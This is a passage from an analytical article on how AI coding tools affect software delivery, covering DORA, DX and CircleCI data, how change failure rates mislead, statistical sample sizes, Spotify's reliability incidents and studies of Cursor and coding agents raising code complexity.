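Some people in the industry argue that faster delivery is worth the extra instability, because users will hardly notice a fault if AI lets a team fix it within minutes.

DORA tested one consequence of this argument. In its data, unstable delivery goes with worse product performance and more burnout. If AI made failures easier to live with, those links should be weaker among people who use AI more. The usual way to look for such a difference is to add a term that multiplies the two scores:

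outcome = a + b × instability + c × AI adoption + d × (instability × AI adoption)

Here b is the harm associated with instability for a person with average AI adoption, and d shows how that harm changes as adoption rises. As an invented example, suppose b is −0.3 for product performance. If d were +0.1, one extra standard deviation of instability would go with a drop of 0.3 for a person with average adoption, but only 0.2 for someone one standard deviation above average. If d were zero, the drop would be 0.3 for both.

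DORA found no evidence that AI adoption reduced the harm from instability. Instability was still associated with clearly worse product performance and more burnout, and the researchers warn that this can cancel the gains from higher throughput.

The finding weakens the case for tolerating failures but doesn't disprove it. A survey needs far more responses to detect a difference between two links than to detect a single link, so this one could have missed a modest weakening. The respondents also answered in mid-2025, when few of them let agents work alone, and agents that diagnose and repair faults might do better. If they do, recovery times should be shorter, but the company data from 2026 do not show this.

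### More deployments and wider swings at DX's customers

*State of AI Impact in Engineering*, by Justin Reock, DX's deputy technology chief, covers more than 500 organisations that use DX's platform for measuring how software teams work. DX sells the platform, and Atlassian, which sells software to those teams, bought the company. The main figures cover April to June 2026, and the trends go back to the third quarter of 2025. DX collects figures such as deployment frequency automatically from customers' tools and also surveys their developers.

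DX used to compare groups by their AI use and against their own earlier results, but it stopped because more than 90% of developers now use AI, leaving too few non-users for a comparison group. The 2026 figures therefore show what happened as AI use spread, including the effects of everything else these companies changed. During that time, the share of code written by AI rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026.

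Deployment frequency rose by double-digit percentages in most customer groups. Organisations with 100 to 749 engineers reported the largest gains, of 26%, 68% and 61% in three successive quarters. If accurate, these increases compound to about 3.4 times the starting frequency. In the latest quarter, deployment frequency rose 14% at the largest organisations and barely changed at the smallest.

More code can account for only part of such an increase. Across the whole sample, the median number of pull requests per engineer, which DX weights by complexity using its own formula, rose 37% over four quarters, from 1.42 to 1.94 a week. Companies that spend heavily on AI may well also improve their release systems, and the deployment count cannot separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of AI.

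Regional differences also suggest that AI use is not the only factor. Deployment frequency jumped at companies based in Silicon Valley, while European companies started from a higher level and stayed nearly flat for two quarters. Reock attributes some of the variation to regulation and to how companies build their systems.

Change failure rates both rose and fell. In the previous quarter's report, some companies' rates had risen by nearly two percentage points. In the second quarter of 2026, the swings reached three points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. A swing that large would take a company at the benchmark from 4 failures per 100 deployments to 7 or 1. Reock attributes these swings to "many organizations" in the summary but to "new outliers" in the body of the report, so it is unclear how common they are. He says the rates already fluctuated before AI and that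 AI has made the fluctuations larger.

Some of this movement could be chance. If a company deploys 100 times a quarter and each deployment has a 4% risk of failure, its failure rate will differ by three percentage points or more from one quarter to the next about a third of the time. At 1,000 deployments a quarter, a difference that large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Most of DX's customers are deploying more often, which should make their failure rates steadier. The wider swings therefore suggest real changes at some of these companies, but they do not show that the average company has become less stable, because some of the swings are large improvements.

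Recovery times are a clearer cause for concern. DX found a shift towards longer repairs, although developers reported that debugging in production had become slightly easier. Reock hypothesises that faults in AI-written code may be harder to trace when the developer who merged it did not fully understand it. DORA counts recovery time as part of throughput, so a company that deploys more often but recovers more slowly has a mixed result even on speed.

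Developers did not feel much faster either. Their ratings of their own delivery speed stayed between 67% and 70% throughout the year, while deployments increased. They also became less confident that their changes would not break anything.

Reock also sees evidence that faster delivery lowers quality. Between 77% and 79% of developers in traditional industries rate their software quality highly, compared with 72% to 73% at technology companies, which merge more pull requests. He concedes that this doesn't prove AI is harming quality. The gap appeared in every quarter, including the earliest, when AI wrote much less of the code, so it probably reflects older differences between the two groups of companies.

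The report mainly advises executives to measure AI spending more closely, and DX benefits when they agree. DX's customers had also chosen to pay for measurement, so they may manage delivery more attentively than most companies.

### Why the figures don't match

The sources measure different things and compare them with different baselines.

| Source | Data | Period | Compared with | Speed | Failures |
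|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2024 | Survey answers from individuals | 2024 | People with lower AI adoption | Lower throughput | Higher instability |
| DORA, 2025 | Survey answers from nearly 5,000 individuals | June–July 2025 | Similar people with lower AI adoption | Higher throughput | Higher instability |
| Reock | Records and surveys from over 500 DX customers | July 2025–June 2026 | Earlier quarters | More frequent deployment in most groups | Wider swings both ways, longer repairs |
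| Confident Commit | More than 22 million test workflows of CircleCI customers | August 2026 | Earlier quarters of 2026 | No clear gain for most teams | Fewer broken main branches, repaired sooner |

The median respondent in DORA's 2025 survey put their team's change failure rate between 8% and 16%, and only one in six put it at 4% or lower. DX uses 4% as the industry benchmark. Both use DORA's definition of a failure, but DORA asks people for an approximate percentage, while DX's platform uses company records. Respondents may overestimate the rate because dramatic failures are easier to remember, and company records miss failures that nobody logged. A team that switched from a survey to a dashboard could see its reported rate fall from 12% to 5% without any change in its software.

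The same difficulty affects the figures on speed. CircleCI's data cover automated tests, and the typical team's main-branch activity was flat between the second and third quarters of 2026. DX's data cover deployments, which rose. Both can be accurate, because teams can release the same merged changes in smaller, more frequent batches, which raises deployment frequency without changing main-branch activity. The two companies also have different customers, and DX groups whole organisations by size, while CircleCI ranks teams.

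The results also depend on when the data was collected, because the tools changed so much. People in DORA's last survey mostly used chat and code completion. By DX's report a year later, AI wrote more than half of the code at DX's customers. A positive link in 2025 and a rise in deployments in 2026 might therefore have different causes, so we can't use either result to confirm the other.

The sources use different baselines. DORA compares people who use AI more with people who use it less at one moment, while DX and CircleCI compare companies or teams with earlier periods. If AI raised delivery speed equally for everyone, DORA's comparison would show no link, while DX's trend would show a gain. If companies became faster for reasons unrelated to AI, DX's trend would rise, but DORA's adjusted comparison might not. Despite these differences, DORA and DX both found some deterioration (more instability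 at DORA, longer recovery at DX), and this agreement is worth taking seriously. CircleCI found fewer broken main branches, which does not contradict the other two because teams catch those failures before release.

### DORA stops its annual survey

In December 2025, DORA was still telling visitors to its survey page to wait for the 2026 survey. In early September 2026, it announced that it would not run a survey or publish a report that year, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). Circei, who runs Waydev, a measurement software company that competes with DX, calls the decision both a pause and the retirement of a ritual. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), the interviewer says Google decided to "no longer run" the survey. It is therefore unclear whether the survey will return.

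DORA continues, and according to Circei it will rely more on qualitative and observational research, such as interviews and studies of teams at work. It also wants to publish faster than a yearly cycle allows. It still has its community of more than 5,000 members and its models of the practices that help teams deliver well.

The reasons are sound, because developers' habits with AI can change within months, and the 2025 findings kept circulating long after the answers were out of date. Riggins, who wrote about the decision for the technology publication LeadDev and spoke to DORA's researchers, agrees that a yearly survey was too slow for AI. Researchers can also use interviews and observation to learn why a team's failures increased, which they can't do with DORA's metrics alone.

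Vendors' benchmarks can't match the breadth of DORA's survey, however. Riggins notes that the survey put about 150 questions to people in thousands of organisations of every size, and she doubts that anyone else can fill the gap. DORA's owner, Google, sells both AI tools and the cloud services on which many teams deploy, so Circei goes too far in arguing that the survey gave companies a neutral comparison with others "by a party with no product to sell you". Still, DORA published findings that were awkward for Google, and it surveyed people regardless of whose measurement software they had bought. Vendors' benchmarks cover only their own customers, and some, including DX's, use formulas that outsiders can't reproduce.

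The DORA survey was always a weaker benchmark for a single team than its reputation suggested. DORA recruited respondents through open invitations and filled gaps with a paid panel, so they were not a random sample of the industry. This matters little to a company that follows DORA's advice and compares each application mainly with its own past performance.

The greater loss is to research on AI, because a 2026 survey could have repeated the 2025 questions after agents had spread and shown whether the link between AI use and delivery instability had grown, shrunk or disappeared. DORA still publishes the questions from 2024 and 2025, so a company can put them to its own staff and compare the answers with the 2025 results. But it couldn't tell how much of any difference came from its own peculiarities and how much from a year or more of change across the industry. Another research group could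 run the same questionnaire more widely, but only while there are still enough light users of AI to compare with heavy ones.

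## How should failures be counted when AI multiplies the number of changes?

Suppose the team behind the service with 100 deployments a quarter adopts a coding agent and starts to deploy 200 times a quarter, while its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. The number of failures more than doubles, from 5 to 12 a quarter, but most managers would ignore a rise of one percentage point on a dashboard.

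Most of the increase in failures comes from the extra deployments. Even at the old rate of 5%, 200 deployments would have produced 10 failures. The higher rate adds the other two.

### Rates, counts and lost time

The change failure rate describes the risk of a single deployment, so it is the right figure for judging whether AI-written changes are riskier than others, or whether to deploy on a Friday afternoon. The number of failures determines how often the team has to interrupt other work to make repairs.

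Users notice failures rather than deployments, and the number they encounter depends partly on how much they use the service. Dividing failures by user-hours, the total time people spend using the service, accounts for this. If people use the example service for 500,000 hours in each quarter, failures rise from 10 to 24 per million user-hours. If use had doubled along with deployments, the rate would have risen only to 12.

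| Measure | Before | After | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate | 5% | 6% | How risky is one deployment? |
| Failures in the quarter | 5 | 12 | How often does the team have to stop and repair something? |
| Failures per million user-hours | 10 | 24 | How often do failures interrupt people, given how much they use the service? |
| Hours of disruption, at one hour per failure | 5 | 12 | How much service did users lose? |

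Lost time is the closest of the four to what users care about, and the team can use it to test the argument that fast repairs make up for more failures. To keep lost time at 5 hours, the team would have to cut its average recovery time from 60 minutes to 25. That is possible, but Reock found that recovery times were getting longer at DX's customers. If failures affect different numbers of people, the team can multiply the length of each failure by the number of people it affected, then add up the user-hours lost.

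One long outage can account for most of the lost time. In the earlier example of five repairs, the two-day repair took 48 of the 50 hours. A quarter without such an outage would look far better even if the team's work had not improved.

A failure count has the opposite weakness to a failure rate, because it makes a team look worse for delivering more. A team that deploys nothing, for example, has no failed deployments. Judging an AI tool therefore requires both the count and the rate, along with some measure of what users gained from the extra deployments.

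### Google's price for the same rise

Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which DORA wrote with a Google Cloud consulting team, offers a calculator for the return on spending on AI tools. Its sample figures include the same rise in the failure rate, from 5% to 6%. The calculator puts a price on failures with this formula:

yearly cost of failures = deployments × change failure rate × hours to recover × cost of downtime per hour

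- Before AI: 50 × 5% × 4 hours × $100,000 = $1,000,000.
- With AI: 56 × 6% × 4 hours × $100,000 = $1,344,000.

The difference is $344,000 a year, of which $120,000 comes from the six extra deployments at the old failure rate and $224,000 from the higher rate. Google attributes the difference to the higher rate, and InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* repeats this explanation.

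This cost hardly matters in the sample calculation. Google subtracts it from almost $1 million in revenue from six extra features and $11 million in saved developer time, which assumes that each of 500 technical staff saves about an eighth of their working hours. The first-year return on an $8.4 million investment is 39%.

The result depends heavily on the number of deployments, however, and 50 a year is few for 500 technical staff. If the company deployed as often as the example service, its deployments would rise from 400 to 800 a year and its failures from 20 to 48. At $400,000 each, the extra failures would cost $11.2 million and cancel the entire saving in developers' time. That figure is also implausible, because the formula assigns the same cost to every failure, while frequent deployments tend to be small and quick to repair.

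Google's calculator also defines a failure more loosely than Harvey does. Its input is the share of changes that "result in degraded service", whether or not anyone has to step in immediately, and it calculates the cost of each hour as if the whole system were down. It assumes the same recovery time before and after adoption, and leaves out the rework rate for simplicity. Google calls the output a "high-uncertainty estimate" meant to start a conversation. DORA did not measure the rise to 6%, which is one of the calculator's sample inputs and should be replaced with a company's own figures.

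### How the failure rate can mislead

A deployment may contain one change or fifty. If each change has a probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, a deployment with n changes fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a team makes 500 changes a quarter, each with a 1% risk of causing a failure. If it deploys them five at a time, about five of its 100 deployments will fail, a rate of 4.9%. If it deploys each change separately, about five of its 500 deployments will fail, a rate of 1%. The failure rate is four fifths lower, but users meet just as many faults. Now suppose AI doubles the changes to 1,000 but the team still deploys 100 times, with ten changes in each deployment. The failure rate rises to 9.6%, although each change is as safe as before. Counting failures per merged change as well would show that the risk per change stayed about the same in both cases.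 The main advantage of small deployments is quicker recovery, which can be measured by the time lost to failures.

Routine changes can also hide a rise in failures within one service, much as the mobile app's safer deployments hid the billing system's decline. Suppose AI makes the example team's ordinary changes riskier, so that 7 of 100 deployments fail instead of 5. In the same quarter, the team starts automating upgrades of the outside code libraries it uses, which adds 100 deployments with one failure. The overall failure rate falls from 5% to 4%.

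Companies now make such routine changes in very large numbers. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most of which the company merged without human involvement. Agents add to the volume. According to Smith's *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math* (2026), GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the previous year's total. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), an engineer at Imprint, whose software handles payments, describes merging 170 pull requests in seven days. About 150 went into production, more than the example team deploys in a quarter.

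Not all of those 150 reached users. Many teams deploy a new feature behind a switch that keeps it hidden until release. Hidden code can hardly fail for users, but its deployment still counts in the denominator. If the feature breaks when the team turns it on, the failure may not be counted, because turning it on is not a deployment.

The remedy is to sort changes by type before deployment and calculate a separate failure rate for each type. Imprint has a suitable sorting rule, although it uses the rule to speed up reviews. According to *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026), the build system marks a pull request as small if it has fewer than 1,000 lines, touches only a few services and no shared libraries, has no serious findings from an AI reviewer, and comes from an author who has already merged at least ten changes to that service. People can't alter the mark, even after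 a change fails. The 1,000-line limit is generous, though, given that the median pull request at He and colleagues' company had 61 lines.

Some failures take weeks to appear, which makes the monthly failure rate look too low when deployments are increasing. Suppose 6% of deployments fail, and half of these failures appear in the month of the deployment and half in the month after. A team with a steady 100 deployments a month sees three failures from this month's work and three from last month's, so a dashboard that divides the month's failures by its deployments correctly shows 6%. If the team then doubles its deployments to 200, that month it sees six failures from new work and three from old, and the dashboard shows 9 in 200, or 4.5%. The tool seems to have made releases safer, although 6% of deployments still fail. A team can avoid this error by assigning each failure to the month of the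 deployment that caused it, following every deployment for the same period, such as 90 days, and publishing a month's rate only when that period has ended for all of the month's deployments.

Failures also differ in severity, and a single rate counts a misplaced icon the same as a day without payments. Reporting each severity level separately helps, and Imprint does this in part. Its average engineer merges four times as many pull requests as two years ago, yet *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* reports that incidents fell 42% from one half-year to the next, and critical incidents 78%. These are counts, so extra deployments can't have diluted them, and they show that more changes need not mean more failures. But the company reported the percentages itself, without the underlying numbers, and the 78% could be a fall from nine critical incidents to two. A comparison of two half-years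 also can't show whether incidents rose or fell over the two years in which pull requests per engineer quadrupled.

Teams also have to decide what counts as a failure. Borderline cases include a new version that a system sends to 1% of users and withdraws automatically if errors rise, a fault that the team removes by switching off a feature, and one that an agent repairs before anybody logs an incident. In the example, two such cases among 200 deployments move the rate by one percentage point, as much as the rise from 5% to 6%. A company should write down its rules before it introduces a tool and apply them to the earlier period too. It can test the rules by having two people independently classify the same sample of incidents without knowing whether AI wrote the code.

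### Which change caused the failure?

A team can count its failures without knowing what caused them. But to compare AI-written changes with others, it has to link each failure to the change that caused it, and every method of doing so is sometimes wrong.

The simplest method is to attribute each incident to the latest deployment before it. This works when a service deploys once a week. At 200 deployments a quarter, or about three per working day, a fault that takes a day to appear will probably be attributed to the wrong deployment. The method therefore becomes less accurate as AI increases the number of deployments. Random errors in attribution make the failure rates of different groups look closer than they are. If AI-written changes fail 8% of the time and an equal number of other changes fail 4% of the time, but half of the failures are attributed at random, the measured rates will be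 7% and 5%.

Engineers who investigate an incident can usually do better, because they can recognise a fault that lay hidden for months or one caused by two changes in combination. But many teams write a full review only after serious incidents, and an engineer may hesitate to name a colleague's change as the cause. Imprint asks its staff to treat any error from a small change as a failure of its systems and to respond by improving tests or tools, which should make people more willing to name the change.

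Reverts give a precise link to the original change, because the version control system records which commit a developer undid. But they miss every failure that a team repairs in another way, such as with a hotfix or by switching off the feature. They also include changes that developers withdrew for reasons unrelated to failure, such as a product manager's change of plan. If agents make it easier to write a repair than to undo a change, reverts will become rarer without any improvement in quality. A stable revert rate can also accompany a rise in the number of reverts. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted, but with about three times as many pull requests, the same share means about three times as many reverts.

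**Tracing a fix back to the lines it repairs** can find causes that nobody reverted. Researchers call the standard procedure SZZ, after the initials of its three inventors. It works as follows:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, usually through its link to a bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or altered.
3. For each line, look up the last earlier commit that touched it.
4. Discard any commit that is more recent than the bug report, since it can't have caused the bug. The remaining commits are the suspects.

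Suppose a developer at the online shop writes a line in March that charges for delivery per parcel when it should charge per order. In June an agent tidies the layout of the whole file. A customer complains in July, and a colleague corrects the line. The agent made the last commit to the line before the fix, so a simple version of the procedure attributes the mistake to the agent, although it was already there three months earlier. Better versions skip commits that change only the layout, but they may still attribute the mistake to an agent that renamed a variable. Agents make many such sweeping edits, so these wrong attributions can inflate the number of failures counted against AI.

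The procedure can also miss causes. If the fix only adds a forgotten check, there are no old lines to trace. If an upgrade elsewhere broke a line that had been correct, the procedure identifies the wrong commit. Fixes also often include unrelated tidying, so the procedure can flag commits that didn't cause the failure, especially if an agent wrote the fix and rewrote half the file.

A study can use more than one method to link failures to changes, then have someone check random samples of the links by hand, one from AI-written changes and one from other changes. If the links are wrong more often for one group, the comparison is biased, and collecting more data won't fix it. The study should also report how many failures it couldn't link to any change.

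### How many deployments does it take to see the difference?

Even with perfect records, a single team can't tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 6% in any reasonable time. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of deployments needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. If the team accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, z₁ is 1.960. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), z₂ is 0.842. For rates of 5% and 6%, the square is 7.85, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0564 = 0.1039, and the divisor is 0.01² = 0.0001, which gives about 8,200 deployments in each group. A team that deploys twice a day needs about 11 years to make that many, so a before-and-after comparison needs about 11 years of data on each side.

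Large differences are much easier to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Rise from 5% to | Deployments needed in each group | Quarters at 200 deployments each |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8,200 | 41 |
| 7% | 2,200 | 11 |
| 8% | 1,100 | 5 |
| 10% | 430 | 2 |

A single quarter's data from the example service is therefore nearly worthless for judging the rate. If the true rate rose from 5% to 6%, the measured rate would still fall about a third of the time by chance. DORA's survey can't detect the rise either, because both rates fall within its 4% to 8% answer band.

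The rise in the count is far easier to detect. With an average of 5 failures a quarter before and 12 after, the same reasoning gives 7.85 × (5 + 12) ÷ (12 − 5)², or 2.7 quarters of data on each side. One quarter on each side is too little, because even if the underlying average had not changed, two quarters would differ as much as 5 and 12 do about one time in seven. Failures also tend to come in clusters, so a careful team would collect a full year of data on each side. It could then say with some confidence that users meet more failures, but not whether each deployment has become riskier.

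A company can answer that question by pooling its services. Twenty similar services with 200 deployments each per quarter would produce 4,000 a quarter and reach 8,200 in a little over two quarters. Harvey's warning about mixing teams still applies, so the company should compare each service with its own past and average the differences instead of treating all the deployments as one group.

The formula also assumes that deployments are independent, which they are not. One fault in a shared library can break five deployments in a row, and teams differ in how well they use a new tool. If whole services adopt the tool, with m deployments from each, the required number grows by the factor

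1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much more alike two deployments of the same service are than two from different services. With 200 deployments per service, even an ICC of 0.01 triples the required sample to about 24,000 deployments in each group. Adding services then helps more than collecting more deployments from each.

Measuring for longer also adds data, but AI tools now change so much within a year that later deployments would test a different product from earlier ones.

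The other option is to count a more frequent event, such as rollbacks of any size, alerts or urgent fixes within a week. If 20% of deployments lead to such an event and the share rises by the same fifth, to 24%, a study needs about 1,700 deployments in each group instead of 8,200. This saves time only if these events tend to rise and fall with the failures that users notice. A team that installs better alarms will get more alerts from the same software, so a company should first check in its own past records that quarters with more alerts also had more incidents.

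### Spotify after its merged changes doubled

Spotify is an example of these difficulties in a large company. AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In September 2026 its head of technology, Tyson Singer, described in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* how the company had changed its quality controls in response. Singer is reporting on his own staff's work, and Spotify began offering its development technology to other companies a few weeks later. Even so, his account includes several failures that a change failure rate would have recorded badly or not at all.

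On 24 June, Spotify took hours to publish podcast episodes that normally appear within minutes. A scheduled batch job was competing with new episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing power each episode needed, and a bug in the scheduler had cut the system's output by about 10%. All three contributed, so an incident record that allowed only one cause would have been wrong whichever cause the team chose. Spotify has since fixed the scheduler, added capacity, given batch jobs a lower priority and started monitoring the whole process.

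In another case, an automated library upgrade passed every check and then failed in production. Spotify responded by strengthening the checks, making it possible to roll back more changes, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the software. The scheduling doesn't prevent failures, but it should shorten them because the people who understand the service are at work when they happen.

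Some of Spotify's problems did not come from its own changes. When one of its regional systems fails, the company moves the traffic to another region. The AI boom has made computing capacity scarce, so Spotify had less to spare in 2026, and listeners noticed switches that they would not have noticed before. Singer calls this an indirect effect of AI on quality. No deployment caused these disruptions, so they would count towards lost time but not towards the change failure rate.

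In the mobile app, individual releases could look healthy while small faults accumulated over time or affected only particular phones. Singer says that for more than a decade the company has repeatedly released features, noticed the app's quality decline and then moved people to repairs. He says AI has made these cycles shorter. He denies that AI-assisted code is inherently worse and thinks the company's quality measurements have to keep up with its speed.

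*Quitting Spotify Podcasts over reliability* gives a harsher account from a customer, Gergely, who describes outages on 20 May, 17 June and 24 June that disrupted a weekly podcast in three out of five weeks. Spotify's first published timeline for 24 June was also wrong. Gergely had emailed the company about the problem before its own alarms went off, and Spotify corrected the report after a complaint. A researcher using the original report would have recorded the wrong detection time. Gergely suspects that Spotify has put AI ahead of reliability, which Singer had denied in a conversation in March. The outages alone can't settle that, because neither account shows that AI wrote the faulty code.

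Gergely also quotes a summary of a Spotify podcast with Anthropic, according to which the company deploys 4,500 times a day. At that pace, it would have made about 157,500 deployments between the first outage and the last. Even if one bad deployment caused each of the three outages, they would add only 0.002 percentage points to the company's change failure rate.

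## What happens to code quality in the months and years after adoption?

A deployment can succeed and still make later work harder, which the delivery metrics don't measure. If an agent corrects the shop's delivery charge with 200 tangled lines where 40 would do, somebody who has to change the charge again months later needs two days instead of two hours. Researchers look for such problems in the code repository, where they can measure a project as it stood in any month before or after it adopted an AI tool.

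### What a program can measure in a repository

**Static analysis warnings** come from programs that read code without running it and check it against a list of rules. SonarQube, a widely used example, reports possible bugs, security weaknesses and "code smells", which are patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as an unused variable. The usual measure is the number of warnings in the whole codebase. This count excludes faults that break no rule, such as charging for delivery per parcel instead of per order, and includes some false alarms.

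**Cognitive complexity** is a score for how hard code is to follow. SonarQube adds a point for each branch or loop, plus another point for each branch or loop it is nested inside. Suppose the delivery-charge code loops over the parcels, checks whether each one is heavy and, if so, checks whether the customer is a member. It scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If the same three steps came one after another, they would score 3. An older measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts decision points and adds one, so it gives 4 in both cases. Cognitive complexity is closer to a reader's effort, but it ignores misleading names. Splitting one function into ten small ones also lowers it, even if the reader then has to jump between them.

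**Duplication** is the share of lines that belong to repeated blocks. SonarQube's threshold for a repeated block varies by programming language, but it is usually 10 consecutive repeated statements or 100 repeated words and symbols. The measure doesn't count two functions that do the same job with different code.

**Code churn** is the share of new lines that somebody rewrites or deletes soon after adding them, often within two weeks. **Line survival** follows the same lines for longer:

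survival after k months = lines added in a month that still exist k months later ÷ lines added in that month

If developers add 10,000 lines in March, replace 1,000 of them within two weeks and still have 7,000 a year later, churn is 10% and one-year survival is 70%. A higher value of either figure isn't obviously better or worse. High churn can come from careless code or careful revision, and a line may survive because it is right or because developers are afraid to change it. Reformatting a line also counts as replacing it, unless the measurement program ignores layout changes.

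**Defects traced to a change** come closest to measuring what a company cares about. A program can use the SZZ procedure to estimate, with some error, the share of changes that led to at least one later bug. This measure is also the slowest, because defects appear only after months of use, and those in a rarely used feature may go unnoticed for years.

The large studies of AI adoption rely mainly on warnings and complexity, which a program can calculate for any past version. For churn, the most quoted figures come from GitClear, a firm that sells code analysis. Alenezi lists GitClear's results for 211 million changed lines, in which the share of copied lines rose from 10.6% to 12.3% between 2023 and 2024, while the share of moved lines fell from 15.9% to 9.5%. Developers usually move lines to reorganise existing code so that others can reuse it. The trend fits the worry that AI tools make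 it easier to write something again than to find it, but the data include no comparison group of developers without AI.

### Why totals mislead

Almost all of these counts rise as a project grows. Suppose the shop's codebase has 100,000 lines and 2,000 warnings, or 20 per 1,000 lines. With AI it grows to 200,000 lines and 3,600 warnings, or 18 per 1,000. Developers now have 1,600 more warnings to work through, an 80% increase, but the density is down 10%, so the code is slightly cleaner on average.

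Density can also mislead, because it falls when an agent adds 50,000 lines of simple, repetitive code, even if no existing file improves. Studies that report only totals tend to make fast-growing projects look bad, and those that report only densities can make them look good.

### Cursor: a two-month sprint and lasting complexity

The most detailed evidence on what follows adoption concerns Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that can search a project, edit several files at once and run tests while a developer supervises. Projects can store instructions for Cursor in a file in the repository, and the first commit of that file gives a rough adoption date. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues used these files to find 806 open-source projects on GitHub, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. (This is not the study of the company that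 doubled its pull requests, though both have a lead author named He.) All the projects had at least 10 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Most were small, with a median of three contributors and 209 commits.

For each adopter, the researchers looked for three projects that never adopted Cursor, used the same main programming language and had similar activity over the previous six months. This gave 1,380 comparison projects. They used monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025 to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without Cursor, then subtracted the prediction from the actual figures, a form of difference-in-differences.

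In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits than predicted and added three to five times as many lines. In the second month they made 14.5% more commits, and after that the gain disappeared. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, commits were up by 2.6%, which could be chance, and lines added were up by 29%.

Warnings were 30.3% higher on average and cognitive complexity 41.6% higher, and both stayed above their old level through the six months that the researchers plotted. (The paper's discussion section gives the rise in complexity as 25%; the 41.6% is from its table of estimates.) Duplication rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

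Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. In a second model, a codebase that grew by 10% gained about 8% more warnings. Once that model accounted for size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%. The first comparison also controlled for lines of code, so its results are hard to reconcile with the second model's. The researchers interpret this to mean that Cursor projects collected warnings at about the same rate as any project growing equally fast, but that their code became more complex than growth alone would explain. The increase in complexity is therefore more worrying than the increase in warnings.

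Several checks support the finding that warnings and complexity rose. The rise was larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused it. It was smaller but still present in projects with at least 10 commits a month, and it remained in the 382 projects with possible traces of other AI tools.

### How tangled code slowed later work

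He and colleagues also tested whether the lower quality helped to end the burst of speed. A correlation alone can't show this, because hurried work adds complexity and complexity in turn slows work. They therefore used the generalised method of moments, a technique from economics, which relies only on the part of a month's complexity that is predictable from its values two and three months earlier. Events in the current month can't have changed those earlier values.

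In the model, the number of lines added in the next month changes by the factor

(new complexity ÷ old complexity)^−0.718

or, for warnings, by the same ratio to the power −0.588. Doubling the complexity therefore gives 2^−0.718 = 0.61, or 39% fewer new lines, and doubling the warnings gives 33% fewer. The paper's text states larger losses, 64.5% and 50.3%, but these do not follow from the coefficients in its own table.

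In the average Cursor project, complexity rose 42% and warnings rose 30%. By the same formula, the rise in complexity reduces the next month's new lines by about 22%, and the rise in warnings reduces them by about 14%. The two losses overlap, so adding them would count some of the slowdown twice.

The rise in complexity and warnings isn't enough to explain why the early gain in speed ended. In the same model, Cursor itself nearly tripled the number of lines added. Complexity would have to reach more than four times its old level, or warnings about six times, to cancel that. The researchers suspect that many developers also stopped using Cursor, after trying it enthusiastically on tasks where it did well and then running into ones where it did badly. The gain in speed did continue in months when developers were still editing their Cursor files. This is only weak support for the explanation,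 because people also tend to edit such files when they are busy with the project.

Lines added are a doubtful measure of speed, whether they rise or fall. A team that starts to reuse its own code, for example, will write fewer lines and may deliver more. The result is therefore better evidence that messy code reduces how much code a team later writes than that it slows the delivery of features.

### Do coding agents repeat the pattern?

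Cursor's users supervise it as it works. Agents that return a finished pull request might behave differently, for better or worse. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied open-source projects that had accepted agents as contributors. It measured the effect of adding agents in 117 projects that already showed traces of an AI-enabled IDE (an editor with built-in programming tools) and in 401 that had shown none, but did not compare agents with these editors directly. All three authors had worked on the Cursor study and used the same method here, so their results extend that study but do not independently check it.

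The table gives the average change after adoption in both studies. An asterisk marks estimates that could easily be chance.

| Measure | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

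The paper's headline figures, 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity, are roughly the averages of its two groups.

In projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, the gain in speed lasted. Lines added tripled in the first month and were still between 49% and 109% above prediction over the following six months. In projects where developers already had an AI editor, commits rose by 16% to 28% for about three months and then fell, until by the sixth month they were 35% below prediction. Code complexity rose in both groups, so the second group ended up with more complex code and no lasting gain in speed.

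The evidence for the second group is limited, however. Its 117 projects were compared with only 73 others, and the true change in warnings could be anywhere from a 5% fall to a 49% rise. Complexity in this group was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. The AI editors may have begun to raise it, as the Cursor study would suggest, or these projects may have been changing for some other reason. Either way, the agents can't have caused all of the 43%.

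Comparable projects were also hard to find. The researchers matched projects using a model that estimated how likely each one was to adopt an agent. The model scored 0.92 to 0.99 at telling adopters from non-adopters, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could separate them this well because adopters were very different from most other projects, which left few good matches. In the Cursor study the score was 0.83 to 0.91, which leaves more room for fair comparisons.

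### A few pages of instructions

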